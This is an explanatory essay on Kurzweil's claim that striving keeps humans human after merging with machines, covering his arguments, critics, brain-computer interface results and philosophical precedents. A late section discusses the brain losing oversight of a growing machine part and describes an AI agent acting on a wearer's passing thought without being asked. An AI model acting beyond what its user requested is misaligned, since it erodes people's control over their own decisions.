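# Merging with machines: is the drive to self-improve what stays human, and what else would carry over?

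## Kurzweil's claim about what stays human

The Singularity is a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that it irreversibly transforms human life. Ray Kurzweil gave the word this sense and popularized it in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Kurzweil is an American inventor whose inventions include an early flatbed scanner and a reading machine for the blind, and he has published forecasts about computing for more than three decades. He expects the Singularity around 2045, and he expects people to merge with their machines during it and remain human.

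### The word and the forecast

Futurists took the word "singularity" from mathematics and astrophysics. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function has no defined value. For example, 1/x grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero, and is undefined at zero. Astrophysicists use the word for the center of a black hole, where density appears to become infinite. Kurzweil traces its application to human history to the mathematician John von Neumann, who spoke in the 1950s of accelerating progress and of a singularity beyond which human affairs could not continue as people knew them. In 1965 I. J. Good proposed a mechanism, the "intelligence explosion". A machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a better successor, which could do the same. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, described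 a point at which people must discard their existing models of the world. The essay's subtitle contains the phrase "post-human era", a label that Kurzweil resists.

Good expected the machines to leave human intelligence far behind, but Kurzweil expects humans to keep up with them. His forecast rests on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which says that each generation of information technology helps engineers make the next, so capability grows exponentially. The growth rates stay finite, and the curve looks vertical only to people who have not enhanced themselves. Others keep up through merger, which means joining a human mind with machine processes so closely that they work as one system. The methods range from brain implants to replacing brain tissue.

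Kurzweil treats the capacity of the biological brain as more or less fixed, but expects the machine part of a merged mind to at least double in power every year, so the machine part would come to dominate. By his figures, it will be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than unaided human intelligence by the end of this century. A mind like this would do almost none of its thinking with a biological brain, so we can ask in what sense it would be human.

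### The claim in 2005

On page 9, Kurzweil writes that after the Singularity there will be no distinction between human and machine, or between physical and virtual reality. He says one trait will remain "unequivocally human" in such a world: humans are a species that "inherently seeks to extend its physical and mental reach beyond current limitations". He gives no argument for this there and turns next to commentators who fear that humanity will lose something vital in the transition. He replies that they have misjudged the technology, because although existing machines lack the subtlety of living people, future ones will match and then far exceed the best human traits.

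On page 30 Kurzweil goes further, writing that future machines will be human even if they are not biological. He says civilization will in many ways be a better example of what people now regard as human than it is today, although the meaning of "human" will move beyond its biological origins.

Kurzweil returns to the subject in chapter 7, under the heading "Still Human?". He objects to some observers calling the time after the Singularity posthuman, because to him being human means "being part of a civilization that seeks to extend its boundaries". In support, he asks how many microscopic robots a person could carry in the brain before ceasing to be human. He also rejects talk of a new species, on the grounds that species is a biological concept and people will be leaving biology behind.

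The two passages differ more than they seem to. In chapter 1 the drive is inherent in a species, while in chapter 7 it belongs to a civilization, and an individual counts as human by being part of that civilization. The later version copes better with an obvious counterexample, the contented person who has no wish to exceed anything, because that person still lives in a striving civilization. But a civilization can admit new members in a way that a species cannot, and Kurzweil does not explain who can join or on what terms. He also begins the chapter 7 sentence with "to me", which suggests that he is explaining how he uses the word "human" rather than reporting a discovery about people.

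### The argument in steps

Kurzweil never lays his reasoning out formally. Put in order, it runs roughly like this:

1. After merger, nobody can draw a line between human and machine.
2. What makes a being human is taking part in the striving to get past present limits.
3. Merged beings will go on striving.
4. So merged beings are human.

The conclusion follows from steps 2 and 3 alone. Step 1 removes a possible objection to them: if living tissue or human birth marked the boundary, a mostly nonbiological being could fall outside it however hard it strove. But step 1 proves very little by itself. The absence of a line is as compatible with everyone having become a machine as with everyone having stayed human, so step 2 is needed to settle which.

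Step 3 is a forecast, which Kurzweil supports by imagining a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and thinking a thousand times faster, so that one calendar year is like a millennium to them. He writes that they would, among other things, invent technology to become even more intelligent, and he takes for granted that they would want to.

Kurzweil expects intelligence to spread until it has saturated the matter and energy of the universe. A civilization that had done this would have few limits left to push against, so if pushing against limits is what makes it human, complete success would put its humanity in doubt. Kurzweil has a possible answer, because he also holds that the purpose of life is to create and appreciate ever-greater knowledge, and knowledge may have no end.

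Kurzweil's argument depends most on step 2, which he defends least. If striving were enough to make a being human, a striving civilization on another planet would be human too, and so would a society of striving machines with no human ancestry. Kurzweil presumably doesn't want that result. He avoids it on page 30 by appealing to ancestry, saying that even nonbiological forms of intelligence will derive from biological design and will continue to represent human civilization. So the striving in step 2 has to be the particular striving that humans began, and being human depends partly on descent, though on page 9 he attributes it to the drive.

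Step 2 may instead be only a definition, as "to me" suggests. The conclusion then follows, but it shows only that the word "human" will still apply to merged beings. That wouldn't reassure someone who fears that such beings will lose tenderness or a sense of humor.

### A weak and a strong reading

Kurzweil's sentence on page 9 can be read as a weak or a strong claim. On the weak reading, the drive to self-improve is the one trait certain to remain recognizably human, though many others may survive as well. On the strong reading, it is the only trait our descendants would share with us.

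The text favors the weak reading. The word "unequivocally" limits the question to a trait that is beyond dispute, which is less than a complete list. The next paragraph is stronger evidence, because Kurzweil promises there that technology will surpass the best of human traits, and he would not do so if he thought only the drive would survive. One page earlier, he lists emotional and moral intelligence among the abilities that information technology will come to include. In chapter 7 he even expects future machines to be more humanlike than present humans, because thinking of the quality of Einstein's or Beethoven's is rare and brief today and would become far more common.

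Kurzweil also sees distinctions between humans and other species besides the drive to self-improve. In the prologue, he writes that humans are unique partly because their intelligence is just above the threshold needed to extend itself and their thumbs let them act on what they work out. In a conversation with Bill Gates, he names other things he would want to keep.

Still, the strong reading has some basis in the text. Kurzweil's phrase "simply this quality" on page 9 sounds exclusive, and the sentence in chapter 7 reads like a definition with only one item. His assurances about the other traits are also of a different kind. His prediction that machines will match the refinement of human feeling concerns their level of performance. Merged beings could reach that level without feeling what their ancestors felt, or without feeling it about the same things. Kurzweil himself expects redesign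 to change some emotional responses to suit bodies far sturdier than ours.

An even better reason for critics to focus on the strong reading is that the four-step argument needs something very like it. Step 2 mentions only striving. If Kurzweil means that other traits matter too, he has to show that they will survive merger before he can reach step 4, and his evidence for that is a forecast about how good the technology will become. If he means that striving is enough whatever else disappears, his conclusion follows, but critics then have a clear claim to dispute.

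### Objections

*The Wonders of Man in the Age of Simulations*, an August 2010 essay in The Fortnightly Review, reads the sentence in something like the strong sense. It interprets Kurzweil as saying that merged beings will keep "the essential human character of intelligent striving", but it calls whether their civilization would be a civilization of humans at all "a real question". It adds that, in describing a period that will transform human life, "transformed" could also mean "superseded".

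The doubt draws on the political theorist Hannah Arendt, with whom the essay begins. She worried that people might come to make their own world so completely that they endanger the side of human life that is subject to fate, nature and chance. Kurzweil's future is a good test case for that worry because people in it choose how long to live, spend more and more time in virtual surroundings, and eventually engineer the universe to their liking. Each success of the drive to self-improve gives people control over something that nobody used to choose. So striving could be a thoroughly human trait, and its complete success could still end human life.

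This is a serious objection to step 2, partly because it could apply even if Kurzweil is right about everything else, including the technology and the claim that merged beings would keep striving. But The Fortnightly Review essay raises the question more than it argues for an answer. It doesn't explain how much fate and chance a life needs to be human. Vaccines and weather forecasts have already reduced the role of both without making anyone less human, so Kurzweil could fairly ask at what point a further reduction would.

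The essay also overstates the case when it suggests that experience would no longer belong to beings with bodies. Kurzweil writes that people need a body and will be able to change it at will. Even with those corrections, he still has to justify his definition of the human. The difficulty of drawing a line counts against every definition, including his, and gives no reason to choose striving over, say, mortality or dependence on other people.

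Morgan (2025), a more recent critic, rejects step 1. *The Singularity Is a Mirror* argues that humans and machines cannot merge because human minds grasp meaning and computers only process information. One would have to become the other, which would not be a merger. The argument depends on Morgan's premise that an immaterial soul and mind animate the brain. Kurzweil thinks of the mind as a pattern of information, and a reader who even partly shares that view will not find a merger impossible on these grounds.

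### The claim in 2024

Kurzweil's sentence about the species that seeks to extend its reach does not appear in the introduction or first chapter of *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), the part that corresponds to its position in the 2005 book. He also changed his definition of the Singularity, from a period of very rapid change that would complete the process of merging with machines to an event that consists of the merger itself. In this account, people add layers of virtual neurons, hosted in the cloud, to their brains and gain millions of times the computing power that biology gave them. AI then becomes "an extension of ourselves" and is no longer a competitor.

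The drive to self-improve is still there in the background. Kurzweil writes of the species' long quest to reinvent its own intelligence, and of a march toward the Singularity that has lasted for millennia. *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, his own summary of the book, traces technology from the first hominid who picked up a stick to reach a higher branch to the language models of 2024, and calls technology "how we extend the reach of our bodies and minds". The wording is very close to that of 2005, but he is now explaining what technology does for people, to calm readers who think of AI as an invasion, rather than telling them what makes a being human.

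Kurzweil also gives other answers to that question, one of them anatomical. He writes that when our ancestors gained more neocortex (the outer layer of the brain, which handles abstract thought) two million years ago, "We became humans", and that adding more of it in the cloud should bring a similar leap. The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of* quotes another answer, in which he calls merging with AI "a means to a higher end" and names making and appreciating creative works, expressing love, and sharing humor as the moments that "define us". He expects merger to enhance all of these. This passage comes close to stating the weak reading, and it centers on several of the things that critics in 2005 feared losing.

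Other parts of Kurzweil's old argument have hardly changed. Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* quotes the 2024 book's claim that future AIs will become part of people, so whatever feats they perform, "it is we who will be doing those things". This repeats step 1, and by saying "we" Kurzweil assumes what a critic would want him to prove. A 2025 review from the Cato Institute places self-redesign, through access to humanity's own "source code", at the core of his new definition, and the same metaphor appears in the prologue of the 2005 book. Morgan finds his view of human nature remarkably consistent across the two books.

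The change is mostly one of emphasis, but it affects the argument. If merging is a means to a higher end, so is the urge to extend one's reach. A merged being that kept the urge but lost its taste for music, affection and jokes would satisfy step 2 of the 2005 argument, but by the 2024 standard it would have lost the end that the urge serves.

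## Merger: from tools to implants to replacement

Kurzweil uses "merger" so broadly that an argument that works for a brain implant may fail for replacing brain tissue. Humans and machines can join in at least five degrees, which differ in what connects to what, which way information flows, and who or what decides.

| Degree | What connects to what | Flow of information | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|---|
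| Using a tool | A person and an outside device, for one task | Both ways, through the senses and muscles | The person |
| Constant reliance on a tool | A person and a device that is always at hand | Both ways, through the senses and muscles | The person, often on the strength of what the device supplies |
| Implant | Neurons and electrodes | Out of the brain, into it, or both | The person, the device or both, depending on the design |
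| Gradual replacement | Artificial parts and the remaining brain tissue | Both ways, along the connections the old tissue had | The whole mixed brain |
| Uploading | A mind and a computer, with no living brain in the system | Inside the computer, and out to any body or virtual world | The uploaded mind, so long as whoever runs the computer allows it |

Gradual replacement means swapping parts of a brain for working artificial equivalents, one at a time. Uploading means moving a mind to a computer, either by replacing every part of the brain in this way or by scanning the brain and copying it. Nobody has done either to a person, and whether the result would be the same person is a separate question from whether the parts would work together.

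### When a tool becomes part of the mind

Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, separate tools from enhancements by asking whether a device changes how a person functions. A calculator gives its user the right answer to a long multiplication by doing the arithmetic for them, without making them any better at it.

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers challenged this boundary in "The Extended Mind" (1998). They imagine Inga, who hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes everything he needs to know in a notebook that he always carries. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address, and goes. Most people would agree that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto's notebook does for him what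 memory does for Inga, so he also believed it before he looked it up. They conclude that part of his mind lies outside his skull. Their argument requires that Otto constantly have the notebook with him, consult it easily, and trust it without checking. They add, less firmly, that he must have endorsed the information earlier.

Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa reply that coupling is not constitution. A thing can have a close causal connection to someone's thinking without being part of it, as a pencil does when a mathematician works out a sum on paper. Clark answers that no single neuron thinks either, so we should ask whether the object belongs to a system that does. This seems right, but it leaves open which systems count, and a closer description of how Otto uses his notebook won't settle that.

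If Clark and Chalmers are right, people began merging with their technology when they learned to write, and nobody thinks Otto is less human for using his notebook. This supports the first step of Kurzweil's argument, that no line separates human from machine. It supports his forecast much less, because the notebook only stores what Otto put into it, while a language model composes new answers. Someone who trusts a model as automatically as Otto trusts his notebook hands over judgment as well as memory, so the trust that would make the model part of the person's mind also moves decisions away from the person.

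### From neural activity to a cursor or a sentence

A brain-computer interface reads signals from the brain, writes signals to it, or does both. Some medical implants already write signals to the brain. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) gives the examples of responsive stimulators for epilepsy and adaptive deep-brain stimulators for Parkinson's disease. These devices detect abnormal brain activity and time their pulses to it, so the patient doesn't choose when a pulse comes.

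The implants that get the most attention mainly read. The best known comes from Neuralink, a company that Elon Musk founded in 2016. Vance, in *The Merge*, a LIFE cover story of November 2026, profiles its first recipient, Noland Arbaugh, who has been paralyzed from the neck down since an accident at a lake. Moving a cursor with the implant takes roughly five steps:

1. A surgeon removes a small disc of skull, and a robot sews fine threads studded with electrodes into the motor cortex, the part of the brain that commands the muscles. Arbaugh's injury stops those commands further down, but his neurons still fire when he tries to move a hand.
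2. The electrodes pick up electrical pulses, called spikes, from nearby neurons, and a device the size of a quarter sends the data wirelessly to a computer.
3. Software converts the pattern of spikes into an estimate of the movement that the person intends. It learns to do this during calibration, when the person attempts movements that the software knows in advance.
4. The computer moves the cursor accordingly and updates the estimate many times a second.
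5. The person sees where the cursor went and corrects it.

The fifth step matters more than it may seem to, because the person learns as well as the software. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink : 21 participants, des essais dans 4 pays, une voix rendue*, which draws on the company's own posts, reports that participants start by trying to move a hand, but within minutes they stop thinking about the hand and the cursor goes where they want.

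Signals from the same neurons drift over time, so a calibration that worked yesterday may work less well today. To address this, Neuralink's engineers used recordings from more than 50,000 hours of use to train networks called encoders, which turn noisy, shifting spikes into stable representations that the next stage of software can read for longer. The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours* describes an experiment in which the company moved a model from one participant to another and left 99% of its internal settings unchanged. The model still outperformed the second participant's existing decoder. *A Generalist Intracortical Motor Decoder* (2025) supports the general approach with 2,000 hours of recordings from more than 30 monkeys and humans, which improved decoding on eight tasks. Apparently the motor signals of different brains have enough in common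 for one person's data to help another.

Speech decoding works similarly, with electrodes over areas that control the mouth and throat. As *A Cross-Species Neural Foundation Model for End-to-End Speech Decoding* explains, most systems first estimate which phonemes (the basic sounds of a language) the person is trying to make, then use a language model to assemble them into a likely sentence. The paper's own system uses a single network to turn brain activity into sentences. Error rates have fallen quickly. In 2023 Francis Willett and colleagues decoded attempted speech at 62 words a minute from a woman with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. They got about 24% of the words wrong with a vocabulary of 125,000 words. A year later Nicholas Card and colleagues got only 2.5% wrong for a man with the same disease, at about half the speed.

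The language model reduces errors by favoring sentences that people are likely to say, so it partly shapes the output. Usually that is harmless, since the user can correct a mistake. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink : privé de parole, il téléphone de nouveau à sa femme* describes a further step, which Neuralink's engineers prototyped during three days at a participant's home in October 2026. The participant thinks the words "Hey Neuralink" followed by a task, and an agent running on Grok, an AI model from Musk's company xAI, carries out the task on the computer. The participant chooses the goal and leaves the steps to the agent, as anyone else using an AI agent does, and the implant only changes how the instruction is given.

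### What the companies have shown

Dent (2026), in *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*, reports that in November 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration let Neuralink begin a pivotal trial, a late-stage study that can support an application to sell a device. This was the company's most important regulatory step so far. By that month, more than 30 people had received the implant, up from 21 in January. Silverman, in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, notes that the FDA has approved only the trial, that the implant remains experimental, and that Neuralink has not announced the trial's size or length. Neuralink's trials are for people with paralysis or lost speech, and no healthy person has received an implant to get ahead of AI.

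Neuralink measures cursor control in bits per second. A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options, so correctly picking one of 1,024 squares every second is 10 bits per second (2^10 = 1,024). The company says able-bodied people average 8 to 10 with a mouse, and several of its participants have reached that range. In an October announcement quoted by ETV Bharat (2026), it reported a record of 11.32 and said calibration had dropped for some users from ten minutes a day to ten minutes a week. Participants have also typed at up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements.

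These are very good results for people who could barely use a computer before. Comparing them with a mouse requires care, though, because scores depend on the test. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, people using an ordinary mouse reached only about 5 to 6 bits per second. With the study's non-surgical interface, they reached less than 0.5, which gives some idea of how much performance a company gives up by avoiding surgery.

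The hardware has also had problems. Threads pulled back from Arbaugh's brain after surgery, and Neuralink says that its fixes improved the signal in 18 of the next 20 participants. McGill writes in *2026 Annual Report* that the clinical implant has 1,024 electrodes and that the company plans to reach more than 3,000 in 2026 and more than 25,000 by 2028.

Three younger companies hope to do without brain surgery, and their aims are a long way ahead of their results:

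- Merge Labs, which Sam Altman of OpenAI helped to start, launched in January 2026 with $252 million. Infobae calls OpenAI the main investor but puts no figure on its share. The company plans to use ultrasound and specially designed molecules to reach neurons without implanting electrodes. Ultrasound detects activity indirectly, through changes in blood flow, and the signals are noisier than those from electrodes.
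- Conduit wants to turn thoughts into text with a headband. Bashkansky (2026), in *Why I’m leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, expects this to become the main way of talking to AI within a couple of years. The evidence so far is a trend: the match in meaning between decoded and actual text improves by about the same amount each time the hours of training data grow tenfold. That leaves open how good the match is now.
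- Subsense, which Kurzweil joined as an adviser in September 2026, plans to send charged nanoparticles into the brain through the nose and control them with magnetic coils in a headset.

Oreskovic (2026), in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, presents the last of these as a possible competitor to Neuralink, though it isn't one yet. Inc. Russia reports that Subsense has raised $27 million and is still running preclinical tests, including some on mice, and that the headset at its September event was a non-working mock-up. At the same event, according to International Business Times' *AI Pioneer Ray Kurzweil Joins Startup Building Brain Interface*, Kurzweil said that "the whole point of humans is to go to greater frontiers". So he still makes the 2005 claim when he speaks, though not in the opening of his latest book, and he now uses it to explain a product.

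Outside these companies, Meta has trained a non-surgical typing decoder on about 22,000 sentences from nine volunteers, who each spent ten hours typing in a scanner that measures the brain's magnetic fields. Physically typing gives a decoder much more information than idle thought would.

Neuralink also has plans that would make it harder to distinguish an implant from a replacement. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) describes neurons that technicians would grow outside the body and lay on the surface of the cortex. The neurons would grow into the brain, and the device would read them with a camera or electrodes and write to them with light. This would add living tissue to the brain without removing any. However, the patent is not evidence that anyone has made this work in a person.

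### Ten bits per second

Musk and others hope that interfaces will eventually carry far more information than speech or typing. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, neuroscientists at Caltech, think the body is not what slows people down. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), they estimate that human behavior runs at about 10 bits per second, whatever the task.

Their method is to ask how many different actions a person could have taken in a given time, ignoring differences that don't matter to the task, such as how hard a typist hits a key. A fast typist manages 120 words a minute, or two a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information, which gives

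2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second.

Slow fingers can't be the whole explanation, because comfortable speech carries about 13 bits per second by the same reasoning. Zheng and Meister also look at tasks in which people take in information without having to act on it immediately. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. One record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, which works out to 11.8 bits per second. A champion who memorized the order of a shuffled deck of cards in under 13 seconds reached about 18 bits per second.

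Their full list runs from about 5 bits per second for memorizing binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognizing objects, so 10 is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. The light-sensitive cells of one eye can take in more than a billion bits per second, about a hundred million times as much as the person acts on. In announcing the work, Caltech concluded that brains would communicate through a neural interface at the same 10 bits per second.

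One reply is that the estimate leaves out most of what brains do. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei, whom Zimmer (2024) interviewed for The New York Times, calls the figure "airtight" for conscious tasks but thinks the rate could be much higher if it covered unconscious processes such as walking (Case Western Reserve University, *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study*, 2025). This is a fair point about the brain, but it gives less help to anyone who wants to instruct a computer faster, since an instruction is usually a conscious choice.

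Matt Angle runs Paradromics, a competitor of Neuralink. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, he accepts that perception and behavior stay below about 50 bits per second across a wide range of tasks. Yet in *Think Fast*, Paradromics advertises more than 200 bits per second for its own device.

Jiang's paper explains how both figures can be right. It separates the capacity of the interface, the brain states that software can decode, and the information that a person selects, confirms and is willing to express. The 200 bits refer to the interface's capacity, and the 10 bits refer to the information the person selects, confirms and is willing to express. Extra capacity is still useful because software may need a lot of noisy data to recover one slow choice reliably, so more electrodes can make an interface more accurate even if its user decides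 no faster.

Jiang admits that nobody has measured whether the brain produces plans faster than the body can carry them out. One reason to doubt it is that mammal brains grew several thousandfold during evolution while their electrical rhythms hardly changed, perhaps because a brain has to coordinate its timing with muscles. Sending information into the brain has limits too. Playing the piano depends on the pianist's own hands and years of correcting mistakes, so copying activity from a pianist's cortex into someone else's would not copy the skill. Jiang leaves open whether facts might be easier to write into a brain than skills.

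All this is a strong objection to the implant as a faster keyboard, but a weaker one to Kurzweil's own proposal, which is to add virtual neurons that would work with the brain as one region works with another. The nervous system carries much more information internally than it puts out through behavior. By Zheng and Meister's figures, the optic nerve can carry up to about 100 million bits per second, and a single neuron in the cortex carries about 10, as much as the behavior of the whole person. An artificial region could in principle exchange information at such rates, but it would need a connection far beyond today's, since the optic nerve has a million fibers and Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes. Even with such a region, a person might think much more before each choice without choosing any faster.

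### Merging to keep pace with AI

Musk and Altman see merger as a way to survive as well as a way to improve. Bashkansky quotes both of them from 2017. Musk said that with a tight enough symbiosis "the AI wouldn't be 'other'", and would relate to a person's cortex as the cortex relates to the limbic system, a group of deeper structures involved in emotion and motivation. Altman wrote that a merge was probably the best-case scenario. He reasoned that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, and that people could avoid this by joining the other side.

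This argument overlooks that merging some people with some AI systems does not stop anyone from building AI that has no human part, and a system that never has to wait for a brain will probably be faster than one that does. To keep pace, merged people need either brains that add something the machines lack or some agreement that holds the other machines back. Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, models the race with AI ability growing exponentially. In the model, a brain-machine interface keeps a person competitive for a while after AI overtakes the unaided brain, but then reaches a limit because any decision that needs the person's real consent still has to pass through the brain. If that is even roughly right, an interface delays the point at which people fall behind, and the length of the delay depends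 on how fast AI improves.

Altman has since used gentler language. He wrote in May 2026 that OpenAI wants to build tools that "augment and elevate people" rather than entities that replace them. In *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* (The Nation, 2026), Émile Torres, a critic of the tech industry's plans for a posthuman future, doubts this reassurance. Torres notes that in 2016 Altman said "I'd love that" about having human brains uploaded to the cloud, and that he later signed up with a company that hopes to preserve brains for this purpose.

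Torres makes two objections. The first is that somebody will own the computers that uploaded minds run on, and Torres expects the very rich to keep everyone else out. The second is that merging requires becoming a new species, which Torres calls digital posthumans. Uploaded minds would have no bodies and would not age, and they could share memories so freely that the boundaries between individuals would dissolve.

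The access objection is the better of the two, though Torres supports it mainly by pointing to what billionaires do now, such as building bunkers. Kurzweil would answer that information technology gets cheaper every year, and phones are a good example. But if the aim is to keep pace with AI, merging has to spread quickly as well as widely. If prices fell gradually, people who couldn't afford to merge for twenty years would spend those years behind both the AI systems and their merged neighbors.

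The second objection applies only to uploading in which minds pool their memories, which uploading doesn't require. A person who uses an implant to move a cursor also keeps a body and a private life. But Torres is right that people who talk about "the merge" easily confuse one degree of joining with another. Vance, for example, writes that Arbaugh has AI fused into his brain, but Arbaugh has electrodes that let software outside his brain estimate where he wants a cursor to go.

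### A shrinking share

Suppose, as Kurzweil does, that the machine part of a merged mind doubles in power every year, and that it starts at just 1% of the power of the biological part. After *t* years it is 0.01 × 2ᵗ times as powerful, so the biological share of the whole is

1 / (1 + 0.01 × 2ᵗ).

| Years after the start | Machine part, relative to the biological part | Biological share of the whole |
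|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 99% |
| 5 | 0.32 | 76% |
| 10 | 10.24 | 9% |
| 15 | 328 | 0.3% |
| 20 | 10,486 | 0.01% |

The two parts are equal before the end of the seventh year. Even if the machine part began a hundred times weaker, every stage would come less than seven years later. The result depends almost entirely on the doubling, which nobody can guarantee, and on the assumption that a single number can measure what brains and computers do.

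A system that is 0.01% biological can still be a merger, if merger only requires the parts to work as one system. But the connection between brain and machine has to keep up with the machine's growth. If the machine doubles every year and the connection grows slowly, as electrode counts have so far, more and more of the machine's activity will have nothing to do with the brain. A useful test is to imagine removing the brain. If the rest of the system would carry on much as before, the brain was contributing little and the machine had in effect replaced the person.

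That test could still favor the brain, because the less capable part of a system can control the more capable part, as a rider controls a stronger horse. Musk's comparison is another example, since the cortex does most of the sophisticated work in a human brain, but much of that work serves hunger, fear and affection, which depend heavily on older structures. The biological part of a merged mind might similarly supply the aims, while the machine worked out how to achieve them.

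Kitamura's model suggests how hard this would be to sustain. It assumes that the processing that makes consent valid must happen in the person's brain. The brain can exchange no more information with the machine than it can handle, so the capacity for consent stays fixed however powerful the machine becomes. This conclusion nearly restates the assumption, which someone who accepts Clark and Chalmers's view of Otto would reject, because the machine could then be part of the person who consents. Still, the numbers are a problem for anyone who wants the brain to stay in charge. At 10 bits per second, a person can answer at most ten yes-or-no questions each second. If the number of decisions made by the machine part doubles every year, the fraction the brain can check halves every year.

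The brain could instead approve general aims and leave the details to the machine, as the owner of a company does with its managers. Owners keep control only if they can find out what the managers are doing and dismiss them. They also depend on what the managers want, and the brain would likewise depend on whatever values the machine had acquired. In a reply to Kurzweil in The Futurist's *Technology and Human Enhancement* (2006), John Smart described human beings as "selective catalysts, not absolute controllers" of technological change, which may also describe the brain's role in such a system.

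A person could also lose control long before the machine part is large. In Bashkansky's optimistic sketch of a morning in 2027, the wearer of a Conduit headband briefly thinks about the next day's lunch with a job candidate. An AI agent picks up the thought, decides that the wearer will want an updated chart for the lunch, and starts work on it. Bashkansky presents this as a convenience, and it may well be one, but the wearer didn't ask for the chart, and the agent decides which thoughts to act on.

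## Self-improvement: what the word covers

A person who had lost control to the machine part of a merged mind might still belong to a system that keeps getting better at things. Whether that would satisfy Kurzweil depends on what he means by improving. Self-improvement means changing oneself, or one's kind, so as to do better by some standard. The word covers at least five activities, and a violinist could try all of them:

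- She practices a difficult passage until she can play it.
- She trains herself to stop envying other players.
- She buys an instrument that carries to the back of the hall.
- She takes a drug that steadies her hands or, one day, gets an implant that sharpens her hearing.
- She helps to build a machine that plays better than she does.

Practice gives the violinist a new ability but mostly doesn't change her aims. Reforming her character does change them, and afterwards she may think her old ambitions petty. The new violin changes neither her ability nor her aims, since without it she plays as she did before. A drug or an implant can change both at once, perhaps in ways she didn't intend. Either counts as enhancement if it raises her above her usual level and doesn't just treat an illness. Building the machine doesn't change how well she plays, so the "self" that improves has to be something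 larger, such as her profession or her species.

Kurzweil's history of technology runs from the hominid's stick to virtual neurons in the cloud, as if making both were the same activity. Jean-Jacques Rousseau drew nearly the opposite lesson from simple tools in *Discourse on the Origin of Inequality Among Men* (1755). He asks whether early man would have been so nimble at climbing trees if he had had a ladder. Civilized people, he argues, would easily beat early man if they had time to collect their machines, but would lose if both sides had no equipment. A tool can extend what people can do with it while reducing what they can do unaided, and whether that is an improvement depends on which of the two one counts.

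### Whose drive, and for what

A civilization can improve without anyone in it wanting to improve. Farmers who save seed from their best plants will transform a crop over the centuries, although each of them only wants a decent harvest. Conversely, a village of ambitious inventors would make no progress if they never taught each other anything. Rousseau imagines a similar case, in which people discover how to make fire and die with the secret, so the next discoverer has to start again.

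The capacity to improve also differs from the desire to improve. Most adults could learn Finnish but do not want to. People who do want to improve may want it for its own sake, as a final aim, or for the sake of something else, as an instrumental aim. One can usually tell which by asking whether they would still want to improve if they could get the other thing without it. If a runner would stop training once somebody handed her a medal, improvement was an instrumental aim for her.

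Kurzweil's description of a species that "inherently seeks" to extend its reach implies desire, since the ability alone would not count as seeking. Not every individual has to have the desire, but a civilization seeks something only in the sense that enough of its members do, or that its institutions reward those who do. For merged beings to keep striving, something in them or in their society would have to motivate them.

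Whether the desire must be final depends on how much Kurzweil is claiming. On the weak reading, an instrumental desire is enough, since people who want to cure diseases will want better tools for as long as there are diseases. On the strong reading, the drive is the only thing merged beings share with us, so it can't be a means to some further shared aim. It would have to be a final aim, or else each side would be striving for the sake of something the other didn't care about. The word "inherently" suggests a final aim, but Kurzweil's later remark that merging is a means to a higher end suggests an instrumental one.

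### The unfinished animal

The idea that humans, unlike other creatures, are unfinished is much older than computers. In Pico della Mirandola's *Oration on the Dignity of Man* (1486), God creates humans last and has no place or gift left to give them. He therefore lets Adam share in what all the other creatures have, and tells him to fashion himself as "the free and proud shaper of your own being". According to Pico, people who only feed and grow become plants, those who live by the senses become brutes, those who reason become heavenly beings, and those who live by intellect become angels and may finally unite with God.

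On this ladder, "better" means higher. Adam can choose his rung, but God set the order of the rungs before Adam arrived. The climb ends at the top, where the soul finds peace. Pico doesn't think that people climb by nature, since he urges his listeners to let a "saving ambition" into their souls, which would be pointless if it were already there. He also doesn't expect the climber to stay human. He writes of a man devoted to his stomach that "you see a plant and not a man", and he describes the perfect contemplative as a divinity dressed in human flesh.

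According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Giovanni Pico della Mirandola* (2008), Pico wrote the speech to introduce a public debate in Rome, which the pope stopped. He never delivered it or gave it a title, and human dignity was not its subject, although readers often take it as a founding text of humanism. His larger project was to persuade people that they could save their souls by using magic and Kabbalah, a Jewish mystical tradition, to turn themselves into angels. That makes him a better precedent for people who hope to leave the human condition by technical means than for those who want to celebrate human nature as it is.

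Rousseau kept the idea that humans are unfinished animals but dropped the idea of a ladder for them to climb. He says a "faculty of self-improvement", found in both the individual and the species, indisputably separates humans from animals. An animal, he says, is fully itself after a few months, and its species is the same after a thousand years. The faculty is strictly a capacity, and only the pressure of circumstances sets it to work. Rousseau's early man eats under an oak, drinks from a brook and falls asleep. He has no foresight or curiosity, and neither the temptation nor the means to change his condition. If Rousseau is right, Kurzweil has mistaken something that happened to people for something they inherently seek. But Rousseau says his state of nature is a hypothesis, not history, so he offers this as a possibility, without evidence.

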